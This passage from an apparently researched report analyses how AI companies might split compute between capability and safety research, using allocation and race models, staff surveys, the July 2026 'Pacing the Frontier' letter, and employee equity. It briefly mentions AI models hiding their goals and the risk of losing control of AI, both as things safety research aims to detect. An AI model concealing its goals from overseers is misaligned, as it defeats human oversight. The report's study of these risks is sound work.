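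Timing makes a large difference. Among policies that take compute only from customers, Gan's best one starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, then lowers the share in steps until it is back at 5 percent halfway up the model's capability scale. Capability grows slowly at first, so the first half of the scale takes up most of the time. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the halfway point comes about 15 months into the 18-month period, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

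Early spending works better partly because knowledge gained sooner protects against more of what follows. It also takes less service away from customers. The company has eight times as many chips by the end of the period, so diverting a tenth of its chips at the start reduces service far less than diverting a tenth at the end.

| Policy | Customer services given up | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
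| Starting split, 5% for safety throughout | 0% | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| Safety compute concentrated early | 11.5% | 51% |
| Early safety compute, larger sacrifice | 34.5% | 34% |
| Early safety compute, very large sacrifice | 69.1% | 21% |

The sacrifice is a percentage of the services customers would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, and 11.5 percent equals about two months of service. The last two policies also take some compute from capability research, because customers value each unit of service more as they have less left. The last column shows diminishing returns. Giving up the first 11.5 percent of services lowers risk by 24 points, the next 23 percent by 17 points, and the next 35 percent by 13.

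These probabilities follow from risks that Gan assumed. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the early policy lowers the probability to 14 percent. In both cases the policy removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard. That proportion depends on another judgement in the same example, which Gan interprets to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If researchers would learn much less in a year, the benefit would be smaller. Gan also assumes that the danger stops when the takeoff period ends. In one version of the model where it continues, a constant policy with the 11.5 percent sacrifice leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

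Gan takes customers' 11.5 percent sacrifice as given and calculates the best way to use it, not how large it should be. Jones's prices could help work out the right size. If losing control of AI meant that everyone died, raising the sacrifice from 11.5 to 34.5 percent would be worth 17 percent of $10 million, or $1.7 million a person, far more than people pay for AI services. If the danger were much lower, the two amounts would be closer.

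The shortage of researchers is a bigger problem for this model than for Jones's. Going from 5 percent of compute to more than a third is a sevenfold jump, and Gan assumes that safety teams can use the extra chips productively from the first day. A real company would need people and planned experiments ready before the takeoff period began. Gan also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the number of chips. If more chips bring more learning, as they probably would for large experiments, one reason for spending early becomes weaker.

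### Spillovers and delay

Gan also tested how much spillovers into capability matter. A regulator had to choose one constant split without knowing which of 13 versions of how safety research might work was true. In the versions without spillovers, the chosen split came within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest risk achievable with full information. With spillovers, the risk was up to 5.9 points above that minimum, even at the smallest sacrifice. Spillovers are a reason for a larger safety share in this model because better models arrive sooner when safety work also improves them. Customers therefore lose less, and a well-informed regulator would use the saving to fund more safety research.

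Spillovers also bring the danger forward, and a safety project has to make up for that. In the companion paper, Gan calculates that when companies develop at full speed, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, out of a total of 1.39. If a spillover has the same effect as extra capability research, a safety project that brings the end of the takeoff forward by a month must remove about 6 percent of the total hazard to break even. The threshold is almost the same if the starting risk is 25 percent. Few single projects could claim to remove that much, but most would also speed up the field by less than a month. A project that brings the end of the takeoff forward by one day needs to remove only about 0.2 percent.

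This suggests judging mixed projects by how much they improve safety relative to capability. Training a model to find errors in another model's code might be a poor use of a safety budget if it mainly speeds up programming, since the company would probably pay for it anyway. A method for detecting whether a model is hiding its goals may do little for capability, so it is a better use of that budget.

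Other critics worry that more safety research would slow AI down and postpone its benefits. In slides from November 2025, Jones illustrates how large those benefits might be by calculating what one-time risk of AI killing everyone people would accept rather than not develop it. People who care a great deal about becoming richer would accept a risk of up to 33 percent, while those who care less would accept at most 2 percent. But if AI also halved death rates, for example by curing cancer and heart disease, even the second group would accept about 25 percent.

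Those figures apply to giving up AI altogether, which is a much greater loss than waiting a few months for it. In Gan's allocation model, each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days. Cutting capability research from 50 to about 41 percent of compute delays it by less than six weeks, and taking the compute from customers instead causes no delay. The loss from delay is a strong argument against a long halt, but a weak one against doubling or tripling the safety share.

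Delay can also be dangerous, because a company that moves slowly spends more months running models it doesn't fully control. Gan includes this effect. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would raise the total risk. Taking compute from capability research removes more hazard than taking it from customers only if safety research is at least about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Anyone who wants to slow down for safety therefore needs a plan for what researchers will do with the time.

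### Why a company would choose less

Even if everyone agreed on the right amount for society, a company might do better by spending less. Suppose two equally matched companies are each worth $50 billion, and the winner of a race gains another $100 billion. Each can be careful, giving a large share of its resources to safety, or fast. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both companies is 10 percent if both are careful, and each fast company adds 5 percentage points. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a fast company beats a careful one 75 percent of the time.

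If both are careful, each has an expected value of 90 percent of $100 billion, which is $90 billion. If company A switches to fast, its expected value becomes 85 percent of $125 billion, or about $106 billion. The other combinations work in the same way, with A's value first:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | $90bn, $90bn | $64bn, $106bn |
| A is fast | $106bn, $64bn | $80bn, $80bn |

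Each company gains by being fast, whatever the other does, so both end up with $80 billion when they could have had $90 billion. If B is careful, A would still choose to be fast unless that added more than 18 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A planner in charge of both companies would reject any added risk, because one of them wins the prize either way. The table also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so a planner acting for the public would be even more cautious.

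Gan reports that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

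In this model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner in expectation. They lower the risk when there are few competitors, because companies put some of the resources into safety, but raise it when there are many. A policy that only restricts compute could therefore backfire in an industry with few leading companies.

In Gan's race model, with three companies and a starting risk of 75 percent, a planner setting a common rule for the industry would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company would require a reduction of at least 0.083, which is 33 times as large, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and fears losing the prize. The factor of 33 isn't independent evidence of how strongly companies compete, because Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would put 50 percent of their compute into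 capability research. At a starting risk of 25 percent, the factor falls to about 7.

One company can reduce the risk by holding back alone, though a common rule would reduce it more. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals also slow down when one company credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is a large benefit, though only 27 percent of the reduction if all three adopted the same restraint.

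Requiring every company to do more safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race either. When Gan raises the safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent for all three companies, they increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. No real business would accept having nothing left for customers. The companies in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, so the result probably exaggerates how much real companies would speed up.

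Competition doesn't always lead to less caution. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-seeking firms whose technology becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of progress in safety. In some cases, firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only slightly past the safe point, but race if they are far past it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience.

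How much a company gives safety research may depend as much on its position in the race as on its view of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Executives may not behave like players in a short game, but the result suggests that a leading company could face pressure to cut its safety share as soon as a rival overtakes it.

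## Finding out what AI company staff think

People who work at AI companies see how their executives respond to competition, and they know more than outsiders about what extra chips or researchers could achieve. Their opinions on what share of resources should go to safety research would be useful to a board, a donor or a regulator, but no public survey has collected them. The available evidence is surveys of AI researchers in general, an open letter that more than a thousand employees signed in July 2026, and press interviews. It is easier to judge that evidence after considering what a good staff survey would involve.

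### Whom to ask

A surveyor first has to decide who counts as staff. The survey could cover everyone on the payroll or only researchers, and it could include or leave out contractors and people who have recently left. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 4,000 other employees, and that 70 percent of the researchers and 40 percent of the others want more for safety research. A survey of researchers would find a large majority in favour, while a survey of all staff would find a minority:

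(1,000 × 70% + 4,000 × 40%) ÷ 5,000 = 46%

The results for researchers and sales staff are both correct, but it makes sense to publish them separately because researchers know more about what the compute could achieve and sales staff know more about what customers would lose. Former employees should also be a separate group, because they can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date and some of them left because they disagreed with the company.

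The best way to draw a sample is to pick names at random from the company's own staff list. With 1,000 answers, the result will usually be within about 3 percentage points of what the whole staff would say, and with 400 answers, within about 5. These margins cover only the error from chance in who gets picked, and they assume that everyone picked responds. A random sample can include too few people from small teams. If 150 of the 5,000 employees work on safety, a random sample of 500 will include only about 15 of them. The surveyor can pick 100 of them instead, then give each of their answers less weight in the company-wide result.

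Outsiders who want to survey a company's staff don't have a staff list, so they can search LinkedIn for employees or ask employees they know to pass on a link to the survey. The second method may exaggerate support for safety research, because people who care about safety tend to know others who do.

A large employer can survey its whole staff about safety and publish the results, as England's National Health Service does every year. *We are not getting safer* (2024), an analysis of the survey's questions on reporting and acting on patient safety concerns, reports that 707,460 of the service's 1.4 million employees answered in 2023. The results were detailed enough to reveal discrepancies at ambulance trusts and between ethnic groups. An AI company with a few thousand staff could do the same. It might learn more, though, by picking 500 people and reminding them several times than by emailing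 everyone once, because a high response rate matters more than a large number of answers.

### Protecting the people who answer

Employees who fear for their pay or their job will not criticise the company in a survey their manager might read. An outside organisation should therefore run the survey and keep the raw answers. It also needs to send reminders to people who haven't replied. It can do so without linking names to opinions by storing the list of respondents separately from the answers.

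A survey can reveal who gave an answer even if it leaves out names. For example, only one interpretability researcher in the London office may have joined in 2021, so a survey that records team, office and starting year would identify that person. Using broad categories reduces this risk, as does not publishing results for any group of fewer than, say, ten people. Written comments are also risky, because colleagues may recognise someone's phrasing or a project they mention.

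Contractors and former employees may need more protection than current staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains companies' answers to questions about their whistleblowing policies, including who can use them and whether people can report anonymously. In some answers, contractors and former employees had narrower reporting channels or weaker protection against retaliation. The companies filled in the questionnaire themselves, so their answers describe the policies but don't show whether staff trust those policies.

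### Wording the question

The simplest question asks whether safety research should get more priority, less, or about the same. It takes a few seconds to answer, and the results are easy to compare with older surveys. But it doesn't measure how much more people want, and the answer depends on what they think safety gets now. Three invented employees at a company where safety research gets 6 percent of research compute show the problem:

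| Employee | Thinks safety gets | Wants safety to get | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 7% | More |
| B | 6% | 30% | More |
| C | 15% | 12% | Less |

A and B give the same answer, although B wants a far larger increase. C answers "less" but wants twice the actual share, because C overestimates the current share. The surveyor could avoid this second problem by stating the current share in the question, or by first asking people to guess it.

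Another approach is to ask people to divide 100 points of compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. This shows how much compute they would give safety research and which other uses they would take it from. As with any question about safety's share, it has to state the total and define safety research. The form should also start blank, because many people will change the numbers only a little if it starts with the current split.

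The average can be misleading. If five people give safety research 5, 5, 10, 10 and 70 points, the average is 20, although four of the five chose 10 or less. The median, the middle answer, is 10. Publishing the full spread of answers would avoid having to choose between the average and the median. Some people may give safety few points because they think it lacks researchers rather than chips, so the survey should also ask them to divide 100 points of staff time.

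The surveyor can also describe two budgets and ask which people prefer. For example, budget A gives safety research 5 percent of compute and releases the next model on time. Budget B gives it 15 percent and releases the model a month late, which is about the delay Gan's model implies when the extra compute comes from capability research. The surveyor randomly varies the delay between respondents. If 70 percent choose B when there is no delay, 50 percent when the delay is two months and 35 percent when it is four, then half of the staff would accept a delay of at least two months for the extra ten percentage points.

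This method shows what people would give up, which the other two do only loosely or not at all. But the results depend on consequences that the surveyor made up. An employee who thinks safety teams couldn't use the extra chips might reject budget B, and the survey would record this as unwillingness to wait. For an executive who has to decide what share safety research gets, the 100-point question is probably the most useful of the three, and asking about priority first takes little extra time. The budgets are worth adding if people have another ten minutes.

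### Opinions an employer might punish

Some employees may not trust even an anonymous survey enough to say whether they agree with a statement such as "my company should delay its next model to give safety research more compute". A list experiment lets them report their opinion without stating it directly. The surveyor randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I use AI tools every day" and "I would rather work from home". The other group sees the same four and the sensitive one. Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.

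Because chance decided who went into which group, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average. Any difference between their averages should therefore come from the sensitive statement. If the average is 2.1 without it and 2.6 with it, about half of the staff agree with it:

2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5

The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all five statements, since answering "five" reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. A surveyor can make this rare by including a harmless statement that almost nobody agrees with, or two harmless statements that few people would agree with together. The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four.

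A list experiment needs many more people than a direct question. Suppose each group has 500 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1, meaning they typically differ from the average by about one statement. The margin of error on the 50 percent is then about 12 points, compared with 3 points if the same 1,000 people had answered directly. A 3-point margin would take about 16,000 people, which is close to the combined staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. The method therefore suits one or two important statements in a large survey.

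The surveyor can also ask another group the sensitive question directly. If 25 percent of that group agree, but the list experiment's estimate is 50 percent, some people are probably hiding their opinion when asked directly. A gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The method also misses employees who are too worried to open the survey.

### When most people don't answer

Suppose 20 percent of a company's staff answer a survey, and 80 percent of those want more for safety research. They make up 16 percent of all staff. Nobody knows what the other 80 percent of the staff think. If none of them want more for safety research, the true share is 16 percent, and if all of them do, it is 96 percent. The range narrows as more people answer, here with 80 percent of them always wanting more:

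| Staff who answer | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 96% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 70% | 56% | 86% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

Surveying more people doesn't narrow the range if the response rate stays the same. If 10,000 of 50,000 people answer, the range is as wide as if 100 of 500 do.

The extremes are unlikely, so it is often more useful to ask how different the silent employees would have to be to change the conclusion. In the first row, a majority of all staff want more for safety research if at least 42.5 percent of the silent employees do:

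(50 − 16) ÷ 80 = 42.5%

The conclusion would therefore be wrong only if the people who didn't answer were about half as likely to be supporters as those who did. That could happen if the survey came from a safety group and supporters were much keener than others to fill it in. The bias could also go the other way, because the most worried employees may be the most afraid to answer.

Surveyors often correct for non-response by weighting. If researchers answered twice as often as sales staff, each researcher's answer counts for half as much. This corrects for differences in response rates between teams, but not within them. If only the researchers who care about safety answered, the weighted results will still overstate how much researchers care about it.

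It works better to go back to some of the people who didn't answer. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 employees answered, and 80 percent of them want more for safety research. The surveyor picks 200 of the 4,000 others at random and persuades 160 of them to answer a single question by phone. If half of those 160 want more, the best estimate for the whole company is 56 percent:

20% × 80% + 80% × 50% = 56%

Because 40 people still haven't answered, the true figure could be anywhere from 48 to 64 percent, before allowing for sampling error. The 160 phone calls narrowed the range from 80 points to 16.

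### Surveys of AI researchers

In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers and offered one in ten respondents a $250 gift card. Of those contacted, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey, and 68 percent of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority than it did. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 12 to 94 percent. But a majority of everyone contacted would agree if at least 46 percent of nonrespondents did, so it is fairly believable that most of this group held that view.

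The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is much weaker evidence about AI company staff than about published AI researchers. Zhang and colleagues chose people by their publications rather than their employer, and Anthropic didn't exist yet. They also defined AI safety broadly. Respondents rated safe self-driving cars among the most important issues to manage, so some of those who wanted safety to get more priority may have been thinking of cars rather than of losing control of AI.

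In the same survey, 31 percent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. A similar question about safety research would separate mild preferences from serious objections, although people don't always do what they tell a surveyor they would.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed conference authors several times, and 2,778 people took part in 2023. About 70 percent of AI researchers think safety research should have higher priority, according to *Expert Opinion* on the reference site EA Crux Project. This is close to the 2019 result, despite major advances in AI in between. The 2023 survey appears to be the newest with published results. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja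 Grace, who leads the project, wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon".

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about beliefs instead of priorities. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. The rest of those emailed included PhD students, some LinkedIn connections and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was also based. About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

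But 43 percent also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that the risks are overstated. The two opinions are compatible, but quoting only one figure would give a very different impression of the field. A question about how much should go to safety research should therefore ask staff to choose between options or name an amount, rather than agree or disagree with a single statement.

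Industry professionals made up 16.3 percent of the 111 respondents to Field's survey, which would be 18 people, but the group's average scores all match fractions with 14 as the denominator, so they probably come from 14 people. "Industry" also covers any company that employs AI engineers or researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, this group's average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57, compared with 1.57 for the safety researchers. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the group is too small and too broadly defined to show what staff at Anthropic or OpenAI think.

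A 2023 expert survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the closest anyone has come to asking about the safety share. For *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. One of the survey's 50 statements was that a "significant fraction" of employees at companies trying to build AGI should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities, and no respondent disagreed with it.

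This unanimous result is of limited use because the statement doesn't give a number. People could agree with it whether they consider 5 percent or 40 percent a significant fraction. Schuett and colleagues also picked people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so respondents were likely to favour safety work. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the 50 practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, but that probably reflects which employees received an invitation.

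Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. These 12 are the only people in any of the four surveys whom readers can identify as working at a frontier company, though some of the unnamed respondents may have worked at one too. At least four of the 12 later signed the July 2026 letter, so the survey and the letter partly reflect the views of the same people.

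Another project could start asking about the safety share with little extra work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters who answer new questions every month. The panel has so far mostly forecast AI's progress and effects. Asking it about dividing compute would show how its opinions changed over time, although industry leaders may not think like the people who work for them.

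xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, listed an employee survey among the information that the company "may publish". The survey would have covered employees' expectations about important developments in AI, such as capability gains and benchmark results, rather than resources for safety. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, included the same item, but the June 2026 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), does not.

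### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is the largest public expression of opinion by AI company staff. The letter asks for US government help with tools for slowing AI development. It calls for an international effort focused on automated AI development, on the grounds that society "may need the option to buy time". It doesn't ask any company to slow down now or mention how companies should divide their compute. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they don't want a pause.

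A copy of the list saved on the day of publication by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Nearly all worked at four companies. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared a slightly later count with the number of employees on LinkedIn, in figures quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*:

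| Employer | Signatories in the saved copy | Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | not given |

The percentages are rough. The Google total appears to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so the true share at DeepMind is lower. LinkedIn totals are also unreliable. Trask's LinkedIn totals for three companies add up to about 26,000 employees, while Olson reported a Glass.ai count of just over 11,000 at four companies. If the LinkedIn totals are too high, the percentages understate the share of staff who signed.

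The share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, but signing was also easier for them. Dario Amodei and several other co-founders signed, and the company endorsed the letter, so employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. OpenAI also endorsed it, and its chief scientist signed, but its chief executive is not among the senior signatories that thezvi lists. The organisers may also have recruited signatories differently at each company. thezvi thinks they concentrated on senior staff, and far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed.

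Almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, even though the two companies with the most signatories supported the letter. Some may have worried about future employers or online abuse rather than their current manager. The Hill reported that six of the 13 current and former employees who signed an earlier open letter, in 2024, were anonymous. Those signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing their concerns, and they asked companies to allow criticism. The increase from 13 signatories to more than 1,100 doesn't show that concern grew equally, because the companies themselves supported the later letter's request.

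People also signed for different reasons, which a count of signatures doesn't show. Seventy signatories left public comments, which akrolsmir also saved. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace isn't dangerous yet but the option to slow down is important. David Clyde, who works on training new models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

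A few comments were about the safety share itself. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean redirecting more of the industry's capabilities towards safety research, without doing less research overall. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was pushing companies to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. These comments show that some employees want a larger safety share, but not how many, because the letter didn't include a question about it.

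Most staff at these companies didn't sign the letter, but that doesn't mean they disagreed, because signing could only show agreement. Some employees may never have seen it. Others may have agreed but disliked petitions, or worried about what their manager would think. Some may have found it too weak, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did in a critique that thezvi quotes. Some surely oppose any preparation for a slowdown, but nobody can tell them apart from the other non-signers.

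A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because many people signed the letter after it was published. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number at publication, and Willison gives 1,324 by 2 August, so at least 190 more people signed within five days. If 4 percent of staff sign and all of them mean it, the share who agree could be anything from 4 to 100 percent. The lower limit is still informative at Anthropic, where roughly one employee in ten publicly or anonymously asked for the means to slow the whole industry down.

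### What employees have told reporters

By November 2026, some employees were expressing much stronger doubts than the letter had. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

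Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. Even if all of them were current employees, they would be about 0.2% of the staff LinkedIn lists at the two companies. People who talk to reporters also tend to be unusually worried, unusually well informed, or both. The article is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are having these arguments, including over whether to train new models at all. It gives little support for the word "many", and Mills doesn't report what share of compute or staff the sources wanted safety research to have.

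The companies didn't deny that there were doubts. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. The companies described what they had done, but didn't say whether their staff think it is enough.

Some insiders also believe that concern increases with rank. The Anthropic researcher who resigned that September wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Many senior people signed the July letter, which fits this claim, but that could also be because the organisers approached senior people first. A staff survey could test the claim by recording whether each person is junior, senior or an executive. These categories are broad enough to protect most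 people's identity. The surveyor would need to compare people doing similar work, because a senior researcher and a junior salesperson differ in more than rank.

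## Allowing for equity and careers

Senior staff and early hires usually own more of their company than other employees do, so they have more money at stake when it decides how much to give safety research. Someone with a lot of shares may oppose anything that lowers the share price, or may be rich enough to object and leave. Career prospects also influence which research people choose and what they are willing to say about it.

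### How staff come to own and sell shares

Many Anthropic employees hold stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. That price averaged 52 cents for options granted up to 2023, and the company listed its shares at $83 in November 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that staff had paper gains of $119 billion on their options at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion depended on people staying. New employees wait six months before any of their equity vests.

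People who leave keep their vested shares, so they still benefit if the price rises. They lose their unvested shares, which discourages staff from leaving or doing anything that could get them dismissed.

Staff at an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20 percent of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that the price in another sale, in April 2026, was $25.91 a share. That was less than a third of the listing price seven months later, so employees who sold early to depend less on the company gave up a lot of money.

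Private sales also give a company some power over former staff, because it decides who may take part. In 2024, US senators asked OpenAI to give up any right to exclude critics from these sales. OpenAI replied that it would not cancel vested equity, but didn't say whether it would give up any such right. A stock market listing largely removes this power. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), so its former staff will depend on private sales for longer.

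Anthropic let eligible staff sell 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and will let them sell another 35 percent after it publishes its 2026 annual results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most employees must commit to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before a sale, and many must do so 60 days before. So an employee who learns that a safety test went badly can't rush to sell before the public finds out, but staff also bear the risk of a falling price for longer.

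Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the company each employee owns. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold equity worth more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees do. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company value, which may explain much of the difference.

### What slower releases would cost an employee

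Suppose an employee owns $4 million in shares, and the company is considering a slower release schedule that would give safety researchers more time. If the delay cuts the share price by a tenth, the employee loses $400,000 and gains some safety, which everyone else gains too.

At Jones's price for risk, lowering everyone's risk of dying by 1 percentage point would be worth about $34 trillion to Americans as a whole, but only $100,000 to the employee, who would still be $300,000 worse off. Judging only by personal gain, the employee would want the risk to fall by at least 4 points before accepting the delay:

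$400,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 4%

The conflict becomes weaker as the employee sells shares. This is how Anthropic's rules would affect it, assuming all the shares have vested and the price is steady until the fall:

| Stage | Value of shares still held | Loss if the price falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | $4.0 million | $400,000 |
| After selling 10% on the first day | $3.6 million | $360,000 |
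| After selling another 35% | $2.2 million | $220,000 |

The share price might not fall by a tenth, especially if rivals slowed down too. Two months after Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for a slowdown, its shares sold for more than the company had first proposed. But investors may not have expected Anthropic to slow down alone, because its prospectus, as thezvi reads it, rules that out.

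Wealth can also have the opposite effect. An employee who has already sold $10 million in shares could lose the rest without living differently, and could resign without needing another job. Rich people also tend to pay more to reduce a risk to their lives, so the 4-point threshold would be lower for them. The pressure to keep quiet is probably strongest for people with large holdings they can't yet sell and little other wealth.

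Anthropic has tried to limit the conflict. It asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Candidates can easily guess the answer the company wants, so the question may not reveal much. Anthropic also gives employees special shares that let them vote on a few matters but have no monetary value. The number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock a person has pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so people who have given up more stock have more say.

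### What people with equity have done

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. That was two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Coxon worked on training models rather than on safety. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners.

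Coxon's resignation shows that unvested equity doesn't always stop people from leaving. It may also support the idea that wealth makes leaving easier, because he still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios adds that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had "presumably" vested, but this is a guess based on how long they had worked at their companies.

Cases like these are also a biased sample, because an employee who wants to resign but stays for the equity doesn't make the news. Andrew Benson, the head of Hill, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could lose by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. If equity keeps people in their jobs, turnover should be low, but people may also stay because they like the work or believe in the company.

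Some employees criticise their company without leaving. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that there was a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, agreed with Coxon that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks added that concern increases with seniority. Their posts show that equity doesn't stop senior staff from describing the danger bluntly, though asking their own company to delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

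A stronger example of equity's influence might be the letter that 95 percent of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023, demanding that the board resign and bring back Sam Altman, whom it had dismissed. At least four employees known for their concerns about safety appear not to have signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Staff shares could have lost much of their value if the company had fallen apart. But people may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or because their colleagues did, and the letter alone isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

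Equity might even change what people sincerely believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that incentives help determine which views seem reasonable inside a company. He therefore wasn't surprised that AI companies conclude it is good for humanity if they win the race. His explanation is plausible, but people who already believed that a company's winning would be good for humanity also had more reason to join it. A staff survey could look for an effect of equity by asking the same people before and after their shares vest, or by comparing people in similar jobs who joined shortly before and after a large rise in the share price.

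### OpenAI's former exit agreements

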